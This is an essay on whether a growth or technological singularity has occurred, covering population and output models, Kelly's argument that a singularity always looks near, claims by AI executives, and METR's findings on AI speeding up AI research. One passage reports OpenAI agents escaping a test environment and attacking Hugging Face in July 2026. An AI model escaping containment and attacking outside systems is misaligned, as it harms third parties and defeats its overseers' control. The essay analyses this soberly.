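| Years it took | 1000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The doublings get shorter until 1975 and then stop shrinking. The doubling after 1995 also took more than 20 years. Alexander's explanation is that richer people used to raise more children, some of whom became inventors. In the twentieth century, people who could afford more children began to have fewer. Output kept growing, but people spent it on things like tractors, which can replace farm workers but can't invent new technology. Growth therefore settled at a steady rate instead of accelerating toward infinity.

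The argument is persuasive in general, but not on timing. A child not born in 1965 would not have been inventing anything by 1975, so falling birth rates can't explain why the doublings stopped shortening then. The world's population also doubled between 1960 and 1999, and the share of people working in research rose. In France and Britain, birth rates had been falling since the nineteenth century, long before growth in world output stopped accelerating. Something else must have contributed, probably that new ideas had become harder to find, as Alexander himself allows. Even so, without the second link, more output no longer automatically produces more inventors, which is enough to remove the reason for expecting infinity.

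Alexander also argues that the industrial revolution did not speed up world output beyond its existing trend. Plotted on a suitable scale, the doubling times of output run roughly along a single line towards the early twenty-first century, with no kink around 1800. On this reading, growth meant more people at the same standard of living before the revolution, and increasingly meant richer people after it. That would still count as a singularity in the transformation sense. But a defender of Shalizi can't cite the smooth hyperbola as evidence that the revolution was a sudden break.

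### A peak instead of infinity

The physicist Victor Yakovenko does find a break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population figures from 10,000 BC to 2023 and concluded that no single hyperbola covers them all. Until about 3000 BC growth was close to exponential and extremely slow, with a doubling time of around 1,900 years. After that it gradually accelerated, following the equation

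N′(t) = N/T + N²/C

with T = 2,800 years and C = 1.09 × 10^12. While the population is small, the first term matters most and growth is nearly exponential. Once the population passes T's share of C, about 390 million people, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. Yakovenko puts that crossing in about 1191. The curve fits until about 1700, and anyone who had extended it from there would have expected infinity in the year 3130.

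The speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1693, and the population moved to a steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. On a graph of 1/N against time, where N is the population, hyperbolic growth is a straight line sloping down to zero. Yakovenko's points follow such a line from about 1800 to 2000, then bend away from it before reaching zero.

He attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This seems doubtful for the early decades. China's population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century without steam engines, helped by newly cleared land and crops from the Americas, and Cohen counts the spread of such crops among the most important causes of the boom. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also arrives at a date of about 1700, but by assuming that history consists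 of six improbable steps and fitting a statistical model to their timing. The agreement between the two dates is therefore weak evidence unless one already accepts the six steps.

To describe what happens near 2030, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

where C now has the value for the steeper curve, 2.63 × 10^11, and τ is a cutoff of 32 years. Long before 2030 the cutoff makes almost no difference. Close to 2030 it keeps the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines.

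Yakovenko justifies a cutoff of this size by the human lifespan. On a hyperbola, the time a population needs to grow substantially is about the same as the time left before the curve becomes infinite. A hundred years before that date, for example, it is about 100 years. Eventually it becomes shorter than a human life, and Yakovenko argues that growth can't speed up much beyond that point. In his formula the shortest growth time is 2τ, or 64 years, which is about as long as a human life.

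But Yakovenko got the 64 years by fitting the curve, and the match with a lifespan came afterwards. A lifespan is also not a hard limit on growth. Around 1980, Kenya's population was growing at nearly 4 percent a year, which is a growth time of about 26 years, less than half of Yakovenko's minimum. World growth slowed because couples chose to have fewer children, and the formula doesn't account for that choice.

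The forecast already looks doubtful. StatisticsTimes, using UN figures, gives a population of 8.232 billion for 2025, which is already above the peak that Yakovenko expected in 2030. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the difference is less than a year's growth. His formula also implies growth of about 0.4 percent in 2026, roughly half the rate that StatisticsTimes reports. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Demographers have repeatedly lowered such forecasts, so the population might peak sooner, but a peak in 2030 would be very surprising.

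### Separate modes of growth

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, later revised) describes world output since two million BC as a combination of exponential "modes", each with its own constant doubling time, rather than as a hyperbola. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. A new mode starts as a small part of the old economy but grows so much faster that it eventually makes up most of the total, and the growth rate of the whole economy jumps.

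A series of exponentials can look like a hyperbola. Suppose a village's income comes almost entirely from fields that double their yield every 900 years, and someone opens a workshop that doubles its output every 15 years. At first the workshop is too small to affect the village's growth rate. After 150 years it has grown a thousandfold, and the village is growing at nearly the workshop's rate. Anyone who looked only at the village's total income would see shrinking doubling times and might draw a curve to infinity, even though one steady rate had just replaced another.

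Christiano's list fits Hanson's model fairly well at both ends. The doublings of 1,000 and 600 years are close to the farming rate, and the recent ones of 15 to 20 years are close to the industrial rate. Hanson's model also leads one to expect a steady rate within a mode, like the one since about 1960, whereas a hyperbola needs a special explanation for it, such as Alexander's. The middle of the list fits less well, because the doubling times took about four centuries to shorten. Hanson accepts that the change to industry was smoother than the change to farming, and he attributes this to industry working alongside farming instead of replacing it. That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how flexible the model is, since enough exponentials can match almost any rising curve.

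Hanson also extrapolates from the earlier jumps, suggesting in *Testing My Growth Model* that within about a century the world could move, in less than five years, to a growth mode in which the economy doubles every month or faster. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, quotes Hanson's condition for such forecasts, which is that a new transition has to resemble the old ones. There are only two transitions between human growth modes to compare, to farming and to industry, and they barely resemble each other because the second was much smoother.

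### Noise and missing data

All these curves have a statistical weakness. Any curve will fit the population data if the random errors around it can be whatever they need to be. David Roodman, an economist who has modelled this history, observed in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that even the Manhattan skyline would fit on those terms.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published Roodman's attempt to do better. In his model, the economy's expected growth depends on its size, and a random shock in each period pushes actual growth above or below that expectation. The next period starts from wherever the last one ended, so a plague or a lucky century of invention has lasting effects. This makes it possible to calculate how surprising each stretch of history is, given everything before it. When the model is fitted to world output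 over the past 12,000 years, output reaches infinity in most of its simulated futures, with a median date of 2047. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable rather than as a literal prediction. When he lets growth use up natural resources, output can collapse instead.

Growth over the past few decades has been surprisingly slow by the standards of Roodman's model. He points out that earlier slowdowns were each followed by a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Because his model includes random shocks, a few slow decades can count as bad luck, which makes the model more realistic than von Foerster's but also harder to refute. If growth stayed at 3 percent for another fifty years, the predicted date of the singularity would just move further into the future.

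Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has studied premodern growth, doubts that the early figures can support any of this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he questions whether growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy before modern times, and he thinks the industrial revolution could just as well have been a single sharp change. His main objection concerns the data. There was no world census in 5000 BC or AD 1000, and published estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 million people to 400 million. Kremer's series puts the population at 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000. If the true figure for the year 1 was 300 million, the population shrank over the next thousand years, and the second row of the table above should show negative growth.

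Most of the long-run series share a source, so comparing them does not correct their errors. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the early numbers in the best-known datasets to a single atlas of population history, published by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones in 1978. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied on it heavily for everything before 1500, and so did Kremer.

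Early output figures are even more doubtful. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong found that the growth rate of world population rose linearly with output per person between roughly 1850 and 1950. DeLong then used this relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. The output series for ancient times is therefore largely the population series in another form, so a curve that fits both should count as only one piece of evidence. Roodman agrees that the numbers are poor, and wonders whether elaborate mathematics helps people understand them better than an ordinary argument would.

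This undercuts the original article's boast that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. On Yakovenko's figures, someone fitting a curve in 1700 would have missed the date by about 1,100 years. Birchenall similarly calculates that an observer in 200 BC, extending the trend since farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The curve looked reliable in 1960 partly because von Foerster and his colleagues chose its constants after seeing the steepest part.

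### Passed or averted?

Growth since about 1500 is much better documented than growth in antiquity. It is hard to dispute that growth in population and output sped up enormously, that population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, and that output growth stopped speeding up in the 1970s. It remains uncertain whether the acceleration was one long curve or a jump from one steady rate to another.

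If growth followed one long curve, "averted" is the right word, because the feedback loop between people and ideas was driving growth towards infinity and broke before it got there. The date von Foerster calculated for a singularity in growth, 13 November 2026, has passed, but nothing new happened that day. Yakovenko's date of 2030 and Roodman's median of 2047 are still to come.

Hanson's reading of the growth figures best supports the claim that the singularity has already passed. The doubling time fell from 900 years to 15, a sixtyfold increase in the growth rate, and that jump is over. But exponential modes never reach infinity, so the jump is not a singularity in the growth sense. It supports Shalizi only in the transformation sense, and by that standard the case for farming is even stronger, since the growth rate rose by a factor of nearly 300 when farmers took over from foragers. Anyone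 who uses Hanson's figures to put the singularity in the nineteenth century should probably accept an earlier and larger one in the Stone Age.

Given the state of the ancient data, the jump seems a little more likely than the long curve, mainly because it needs no special explanation for the steady growth of the past half-century. The two readings give different reasons to expect a future change, but both involve AI. Hanson has long considered machine intelligence the most likely source of a new growth mode. Alexander thinks AI could restore the feedback loop, which broke when more output stopped producing more human inventors. If AI systems can do research, a company can turn money into researchers by buying more computers. The systems would not need to be much cleverer than people for this to work.

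A simple model shows what this would require. Suppose that machines could do every job, including research and the building of more machines. Let M be the stock of machines and A the level of technology:

M′(t) = sAM  and  A′(t)/A = cM / A^β

Here s and c are positive constants. Better technology lets each machine build more machines in a year, and more machines do more research. β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. If β is zero, these are the same equations that Yakovenko uses for population and human know-how, and their solutions reach infinity at a finite date. Raising β to 1, 3 or even 10 delays that date but does not remove it, because the growing number of machines makes up for the added difficulty.

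The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that machines can do every job. If one essential task still needs people, or if the supply of energy or ore grows slowly, that limits everything else, and growth may rise for a while and then settle at a new steady rate, which would look like another of Hanson's modes. AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, but such a loop has to run through the whole economy before it appears in world output. The shortest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years, or about 4.7 percent growth a year, while world output grew by about 3 percent in 2025.

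## Would people know that they had passed a singularity?

A new mode of growth would take some years to show in world output, so people could be living in one now without knowing it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks this ignorance is unavoidable. He argued this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he posted in 2006 on The Technium, a blog named after his word for all technology as one connected system. He reposted it in 2026 with a preface saying that a singularity will always look as if it is about to happen, even after it has.

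### Kelly's argument

Kelly argues that people can recognise a shift from one level of organisation to the next only once they have reached the new level. A mind is beyond anything a single neuron could grasp, yet a brain grows one neuron at a time, and at no point in the process does a mind suddenly arrive. He thinks that language came about in the same way. In a joke he retells, a caveman at a campfire announces that everyone is talking, and his friend assumes he is drunk. Kelly says that this could never have happened, because people acquired language too gradually to notice. The technology writer Esther Dyson suggested to him that waking up is similar, since dreamers don't know that they could wake. (Some do, in fact.)

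In his 2008 post *Thinkism*, Kelly explained why even a superhuman machine might cause no obvious break. He imagined people discovering a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. Curing ageing would take experiments on living cells, which grow at their own pace, and physicists would still have to build their colliders. People would wonder why the singularity never came, and would realise only much later, after unexpected benefits, that it had already happened.

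What Is Future's *Think Twice* (2013) replies that experiments could go much faster, because a machine could run thousands at once and choose the most informative ones. During the six years of the Second World War, engineers took jet fighters, ballistic missiles and nuclear bombs from early experiments to combat use, although the laws of physics had not changed. This is a good objection to Kelly's timing, since patients would notice if new drugs took one year to develop instead of ten.

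Another weakness of the comparison with neurons is that people, unlike neurons, can keep records. They can compare this year's figures with those from their grandparents' time, so they may be able to detect a change that is too slow to feel.

### Which curves have a special date?

Part of Kelly's case is mathematical. Suppose that a quantity X doubles every d years:

X(t) = X(0) · 2^(t/d)

Its value s years later is

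X(t + s) = 2^(s/d) · X(t)

Moving an exponential curve along the time axis therefore only multiplies it by a constant. If computing power doubles every two years, a graph drawn in 2016 has the same shape as one drawn in 2006, but the numbers on its vertical axis are 32 times larger. The last point of the 2006 graph, which was at the top of a steep climb, is 3 percent of the way up the 2016 graph, in the part that looks flat. Kelly's essay includes graphs by Philip Winston that show this happening repeatedly. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth also says that the future looks steep and the past flat from every point on an exponential curve, so steepness is not evidence of a turning point.

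A hyperbolic curve is different because no single constant turns a later stretch of it into an earlier one. In the earlier example, X = 100 / (100 − t), which reaches infinity in year 100, X grows by 11 percent in the ten years after year 0, 25 percent in the ten years after year 50, and 100 percent in the ten years after year 80. One can also work out the date from the percentage growth rate, which equals 1 / (100 − t). At 2 percent a year, infinity is 50 years off; at 4 percent, it is 25 years off. One measurement can't distinguish this from exponential growth at 2 percent, but a second one 25 years later can.

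Kelly also applies his argument to a graph that it doesn't fit. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales. The points lie roughly on a straight line. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it suggested that the singularity was happening now. Kelly says that someone in 1800 would have got the same result.

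Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He was right, because on a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the present itself is infinitely far away. But the straight line shows a hyperbolic pattern rather than exponential growth, because each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time left until the date from which one counts back. If the fraction is a tenth and the date is 2000, major events around 1790 would be about 21 years apart. Franklin would have needed them to be one year apart to get a straight line ending in 1800, so his line would have levelled off. He could have straightened it by adding recent events that later writers left out. Since people remember recent events better, he might well have done so, and Kurzweil's own list may have the same bias.

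Kurzweil's better reply concerns the size of the numbers. He accepts that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. But when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, although both were three doublings. If some effect begins when X reaches a level L, its date is

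t = d · log₂(L / X(0))

A network of 10,000 computers that doubles every year reaches a million after 6.6 years. Nothing in the shape of the growth curve marks that moment. Whether reaching a million matters depends on what people can do with that many connected computers.

A reader of the 2026 repost also objected that a shift to a new level doesn't have to show up as a change of speed. If a lake cools by one degree a day, the rate of cooling doesn't show which day it freezes, but people can see the ice. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas, and wrote that such a shift could come "any day now". His argument against exponential curves therefore leaves open whether a real threshold is still to come or has already passed.

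### The event horizon, from outside and inside

Kurzweil also told Kelly that infinity is irrelevant to the singularity, although his book introduces the word with y = 1/x. He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, but he thinks people can still work out something about what lies beyond it. He agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event", so Fortune (2026) goes too far when it says he predicts an unmistakable break.

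The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same image in 2026, from the point of view of someone falling into a black hole. He told Business Insider that someone who glides over the horizon is from then on "forever separated from the rest of the universe", but that everything seems the same to them as before (quoted in The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Altman had already used the image in June 2025, when he wrote, "We are past the event horizon" (AI News, 2025).

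Kurzweil and Bostrom make different claims. A limit on what people can foresee moves along with them, like the horizon at sea. *The event horizon is near*, a short post on the site naml.us, observes that to someone falling into a black hole, the horizon always appears to be further down. Kelly is therefore right that the singularity is always near, if it means a limit on prediction. But a point of no return stays where it is, and Bostrom's traveller has lost something by crossing it, whether or not they notice.

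The physics supports Bostrom's description, at least for a large black hole. (A small one would tear the traveller apart first.) Silver (2026), in *A Place at the End of Time*, explains that outside observers see a falling object freeze at the horizon, while the object itself crosses in a finite time and experiences nothing unusual. However, the horizon has a definite radius:

r = 2GM/c²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the black hole and c the speed of light. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, r is about 13 million kilometres. A traveller who knew the mass and their own position could calculate when they would cross the horizon, even though they could not feel it. This calculation assumes that nothing else falls in later. Extra mass would enlarge the horizon, so a traveller who seemed to be just outside might already be trapped.

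No comparable formula exists for history, so people can tell whether they have passed a point of no return only by looking for its effects. The industrial revolution is the best case for judging how well they do this.

### When did people notice the industrial revolution?

They noticed quite early. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, and Katigbak, in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants*, trace the idea back to the 1780s:

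| Year | Observer | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | Arthur Young, writer on farming | A revolution "is in the making" in woollens |
| 1789 | William Combe, journalist | Richard Arkwright's spinning machine "portended a considerable revolution" in manufactures |
| 1812 | Robert Southey, poet | A "tremendous change" has gone on for forty years, mostly for the worse |
| 1822 | Lord Liverpool, prime minister | A man who left before 1792 would find the country "entirely altered" |
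| 1845 | Friedrich Engels, socialist writer | Steam engines and cotton machines set off "an industrial revolution" |
| 1884 | Arnold Toynbee, historian | Lectures that made the name standard in English |

The name itself is older than Engels's book. A French newspaper used "Grande Révolution Industrielle" in a headline in 1827, and the economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of "la révolution industrielle" in 1837. (Brewminate, a history website, credits his younger brother, the revolutionary Louis-Auguste.)

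Toynbee dated the Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1840, so Young and Combe were writing about a third of the way through. If it lasted until 1918, the end date in Shalizi's checklist, even Toynbee was writing before it ended. This is strong evidence that some people can recognize such a change while it is happening. In 1812, Southey put its start at about 1772, a date few modern historians would find absurd.

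But these observers could not tell how much the change would matter. Combe was describing one machine in one industry. During the wars with France, which ended in 1815, people feared that the fighting would hurt manufacturing, and afterwards they worried that the wars had kept the boom going artificially. Hardy thinks they could not see a lasting transformation until the recovery of the early 1820s. In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus had argued that population growth would keep dragging the poor back towards subsistence, just as Britain was starting to escape that pattern.

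Observers also missed much of what came before. Cotton exports and steam engines were easy to see, so they paid less attention to the craft industries that had been growing for generations, and to workers who had already moved into manufacturing and trade. Hardy writes that Manchester fits the story of a sudden take-off, but Birmingham, with its older industries, does not.

Kelly and Seth expect people to recognize a singularity in hindsight, but after two centuries historians still disagree about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. Katigbak quotes Rondo Cameron, who called the name "grossly misleading" because machinery improved slowly and continuously, while Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson think that recent scholars have underestimated the break. Distance in time can also make a change look faster than it was. Pesce points out that mass extinctions that seem nearly instantaneous in the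 rocks could take tens of thousands of years or longer.

### Can anyone test for a threshold that nobody feels?

If a threshold left no trace that anyone could ever detect, no evidence could count for or against it. Kelly's view is not quite that empty, because he expects people to recognise the change later. It does mean that ordinary life is no guide in the meantime. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(normal | passed) / P(normal | not passed)

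where the odds are those of having passed a singularity, and each P is the probability that life feels normal in that case. If Kelly and Bostrom are right, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds barely change. A person who says that we have passed a singularity can reply that of course everything feels normal, but cannot use that as evidence.

Fortune notes a different danger in Altman's version, which is that anyone could count each new AI ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. People can also dismiss every sign. A commenter on Snarkmarket's *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder* said in 2009 that once computers beat people at chess, the achievement "lost its threshold power". A fair test therefore has to be set in advance, and it should measure something other than how amazed people are.

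People can test for a singularity in the prediction sense by measuring forecasting errors. They can compare the accuracy of dated forecasts with that of a crude rule, such as assuming that last year's trend will continue. If forecasts used to beat the rule five years ahead and now do so only one year ahead, people can no longer see as far into the future. A wrong forecast is not enough evidence, since long-range forecasts have been failing for two centuries. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 16, 2026* (2026) reports that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, judged that progress in 2025 had run at nearly 65 percent of the pace they predicted. That is a substantial error, but it suggests that they still understood roughly what they were forecasting.

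If a singularity means growth whose percentage rate itself keeps rising, growth rates can show whether one is happening. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to several measures of AI. Scores on MMLU (a broad exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys and the time between new models all followed straight lines. Only the number of papers about "emergence", roughly the unexpected appearance of new abilities, fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in 2034. Pedersen concludes that human attention is heading for infinity but the machines are not. The exam scores are poor evidence for this because they cannot exceed 100 percent.

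One test based on Bostrom's image is whether people can still turn back. Britain had between 7 and 8 million people in 1750 and about 21 million in 1851. The farming methods of 1750 could not have fed them all, so by 1851 a return to the old economy would have meant mass starvation or emigration. People could see from the census that they had crossed a threshold, even if they hadn't felt it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom The Week also quotes, says of AI that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", but the British could have shut their factories in 1851 too. A more informative test would measure how long hospitals, banks and power companies could keep working without AI, and whether that time is getting shorter.

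## Has AI taken humanity past a singularity since 2025?

Kelly expects people to recognise a singularity only in hindsight. Since June 2025, however, some people who run AI companies have announced one several times, usually without explaining the word.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Sense of "singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Undefined, closest to transformation |
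| January 2026 | Elon Musk, who controls a rival AI company | The singularity has arrived | Undefined |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity" | Undefined |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Undefined |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Loosely intelligence, since he calls AI "already superhuman at many things" |
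| 22 November 2026 | Musk | Superintelligence has undeniably arrived, and the singularity with it | Intelligence |
| November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta | AI is capable of automating AI research | Intelligence, though he announces no singularity |

Altman gave the fullest account in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), which describes a singularity that happens "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". He wrote that people get used to each wonder and start asking for the next, and that they will still swim in lakes in the 2030s. This is closest to the transformation sense, but without most of the suddenness. He also called AI that helps researchers build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He granted that it differed from a system rewriting its own code without help, so by his own account the loop Good described had not closed in 2025.

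In July 2026 Altman was less careful, telling the *Relentless* podcast, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk had been making the same argument since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. His November post was a reply to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Two days before that post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof he found with Claude, the company's AI model. El Cronista points out that Musk did not name the model he considered superintelligent.

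Hassabis's claim is weaker, because being in the foothills of a singularity means it is still ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which implies no singularity in the growth sense.

According to Business Today, Wang called the Riemann proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" and argued that AI research demands less, so models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should be able to automate AI research and improve themselves. He thinks they lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to outperform the best people everywhere. He finds this alarming and wants developers to change course.

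All these speakers lead companies or laboratories that build AI, and a company that seems to be making history attracts investors and staff. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show they are wrong. Not everyone with a commercial interest in AI makes the claim. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week.

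### Marcus, LeCun and Bostrom

In the summer of 2026, Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had said what they meant by the term, and he went through several definitions. One is that technology grows beyond human control, and he replied that people can still switch AI off. Another is that people merge with machines through brain implants, which nobody has done. A third is that people can no longer see ahead, and he thought they still could. A fourth is the arrival of Good's ultraintelligent machine, and he called the idea that we have one "laughable". He added that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again.

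Marcus is right about brain implants, but none of the executives claims that this merger has already happened. He gives prediction only one sentence, written before the autumn's mathematical results. His case against Good's machine is much more detailed and rests on a list of ten tasks that readers can check.

Both sides have also argued over the break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his July post, Musk was replying to someone who had mentioned the break-in among recent advances. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, answered that the agents were still working on a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus thinks a physical firewall would have prevented it. None of the four senses of "singularity" requires a machine to escape from a test, so the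 break-in is better evidence about security at OpenAI than about whether a singularity has happened.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun answered Musk's November post within hours. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, which engineers call level 5, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old. (LeCun helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI and has founded a company that is trying a different design, so he also has an interest.) Level 5 is a strict test, since few people can drive in all conditions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who expect AI to change society slowly, mention in passing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers. LeCun's point about the 20 hours is harder to answer, because it concerns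 how fast a person can learn something new.

Nick Bostrom, who compared the singularity to gliding into a black hole, also thinks current AI lacks the ability to learn continually, though he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compares working with a model to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An employer can give the model notes about yesterday's work, but the model stays the same until its developers train it again. This probably matters less for a proof that takes six weeks than for a job that takes years to learn.

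### Ten tasks

Marcus took his list from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage will give $20,000 otherwise. They excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and allowed about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task.

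In the summer of 2026, Marcus counted "no more than two" tasks that AI could do. The results since then mostly concern the last two tasks in the list. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents had put the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into the proof-checking language Lean in 24 days. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* credits the core algorithm to a Claude model working without human input.

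| Task | Evidence by early December 2026 | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately | Some models can take in a whole film at once; humour is the doubtful part | Probably |
| Answer questions about an unseen novel, including what it leaves unsaid | A whole novel fits into a model's working memory | Probably |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Models write fluently and can look up sources, but a few inventions would be enough to fail | Unclear |
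| Learn almost any new video game within hours | In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 800 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue* for the first time; newer models are faster | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | A system can look up every case it cites before it finishes | Probably |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Claude's Riemann proof ran to millions of lines, but Lean checked each step, and most software has no such check | Unclear |
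| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | No accepted example | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | No accepted example | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | The 3-SAT algorithm | Yes, if mathematics counts as science |
| Put arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check | The classification of finite simple groups | Almost certainly |

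By this rough count, AI can do about five of the ten tasks, which is more than Marcus allowed but well short of the eight Brundage needs. If AI doesn't write a great book or screenplay, Brundage can win only if all three unclear cases are decided in his favor.

Even ten out of ten would not satisfy Good's definition. But the explosion he described depends only on designing better machines, and a system can excel at that without writing a good film.

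### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. A system capable of it would have to choose a question, think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and judge the results. It would then have to decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run, and test the new model. For the process to continue, the new model would have to be at least as good at all these tasks. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

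Anthropic's leaders say Claude writes more than 90 percent of the company's code, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 employees in March, the median estimate was that its best model at the time increased their output fourfold.

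Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why much faster coding need not mean much faster research. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A researcher who spends half of each week coding, and codes eight times faster, finishes the week's work only 1.8 times faster. If the coding becomes a hundred times faster, the week's work still goes just under twice as fast. Even with that hundredfold speedup, the work goes nine times faster only if coding makes up nine tenths of it.

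The formula leaves out that when code is easy to produce, people try things they would never have written by hand. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that an eightfold rise in code fits two quite different situations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while the extra code adds little to research, or only moderately faster while the extra code adds a lot.

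METR then tried to measure the speed of progress. Anthropic gave METR's researchers 11 weeks of access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In their report of 5 November 2026, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wrote that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The blogger Zvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and not because training compute was growing faster. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone.

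This is the best available evidence that Good's loop has begun, although outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies. It said that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

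The staff's own estimates are much higher. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Amdahl's law could explain part of the gap between 12 and 2. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

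Doubling the speed of research is not enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion. If a new model makes research twice as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes twice as much research, that improvement will take as long as the last one and progress will stay steady. Over the past year, Anthropic's gains seem to have outpaced the growing difficulty. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop this in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that forecast because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

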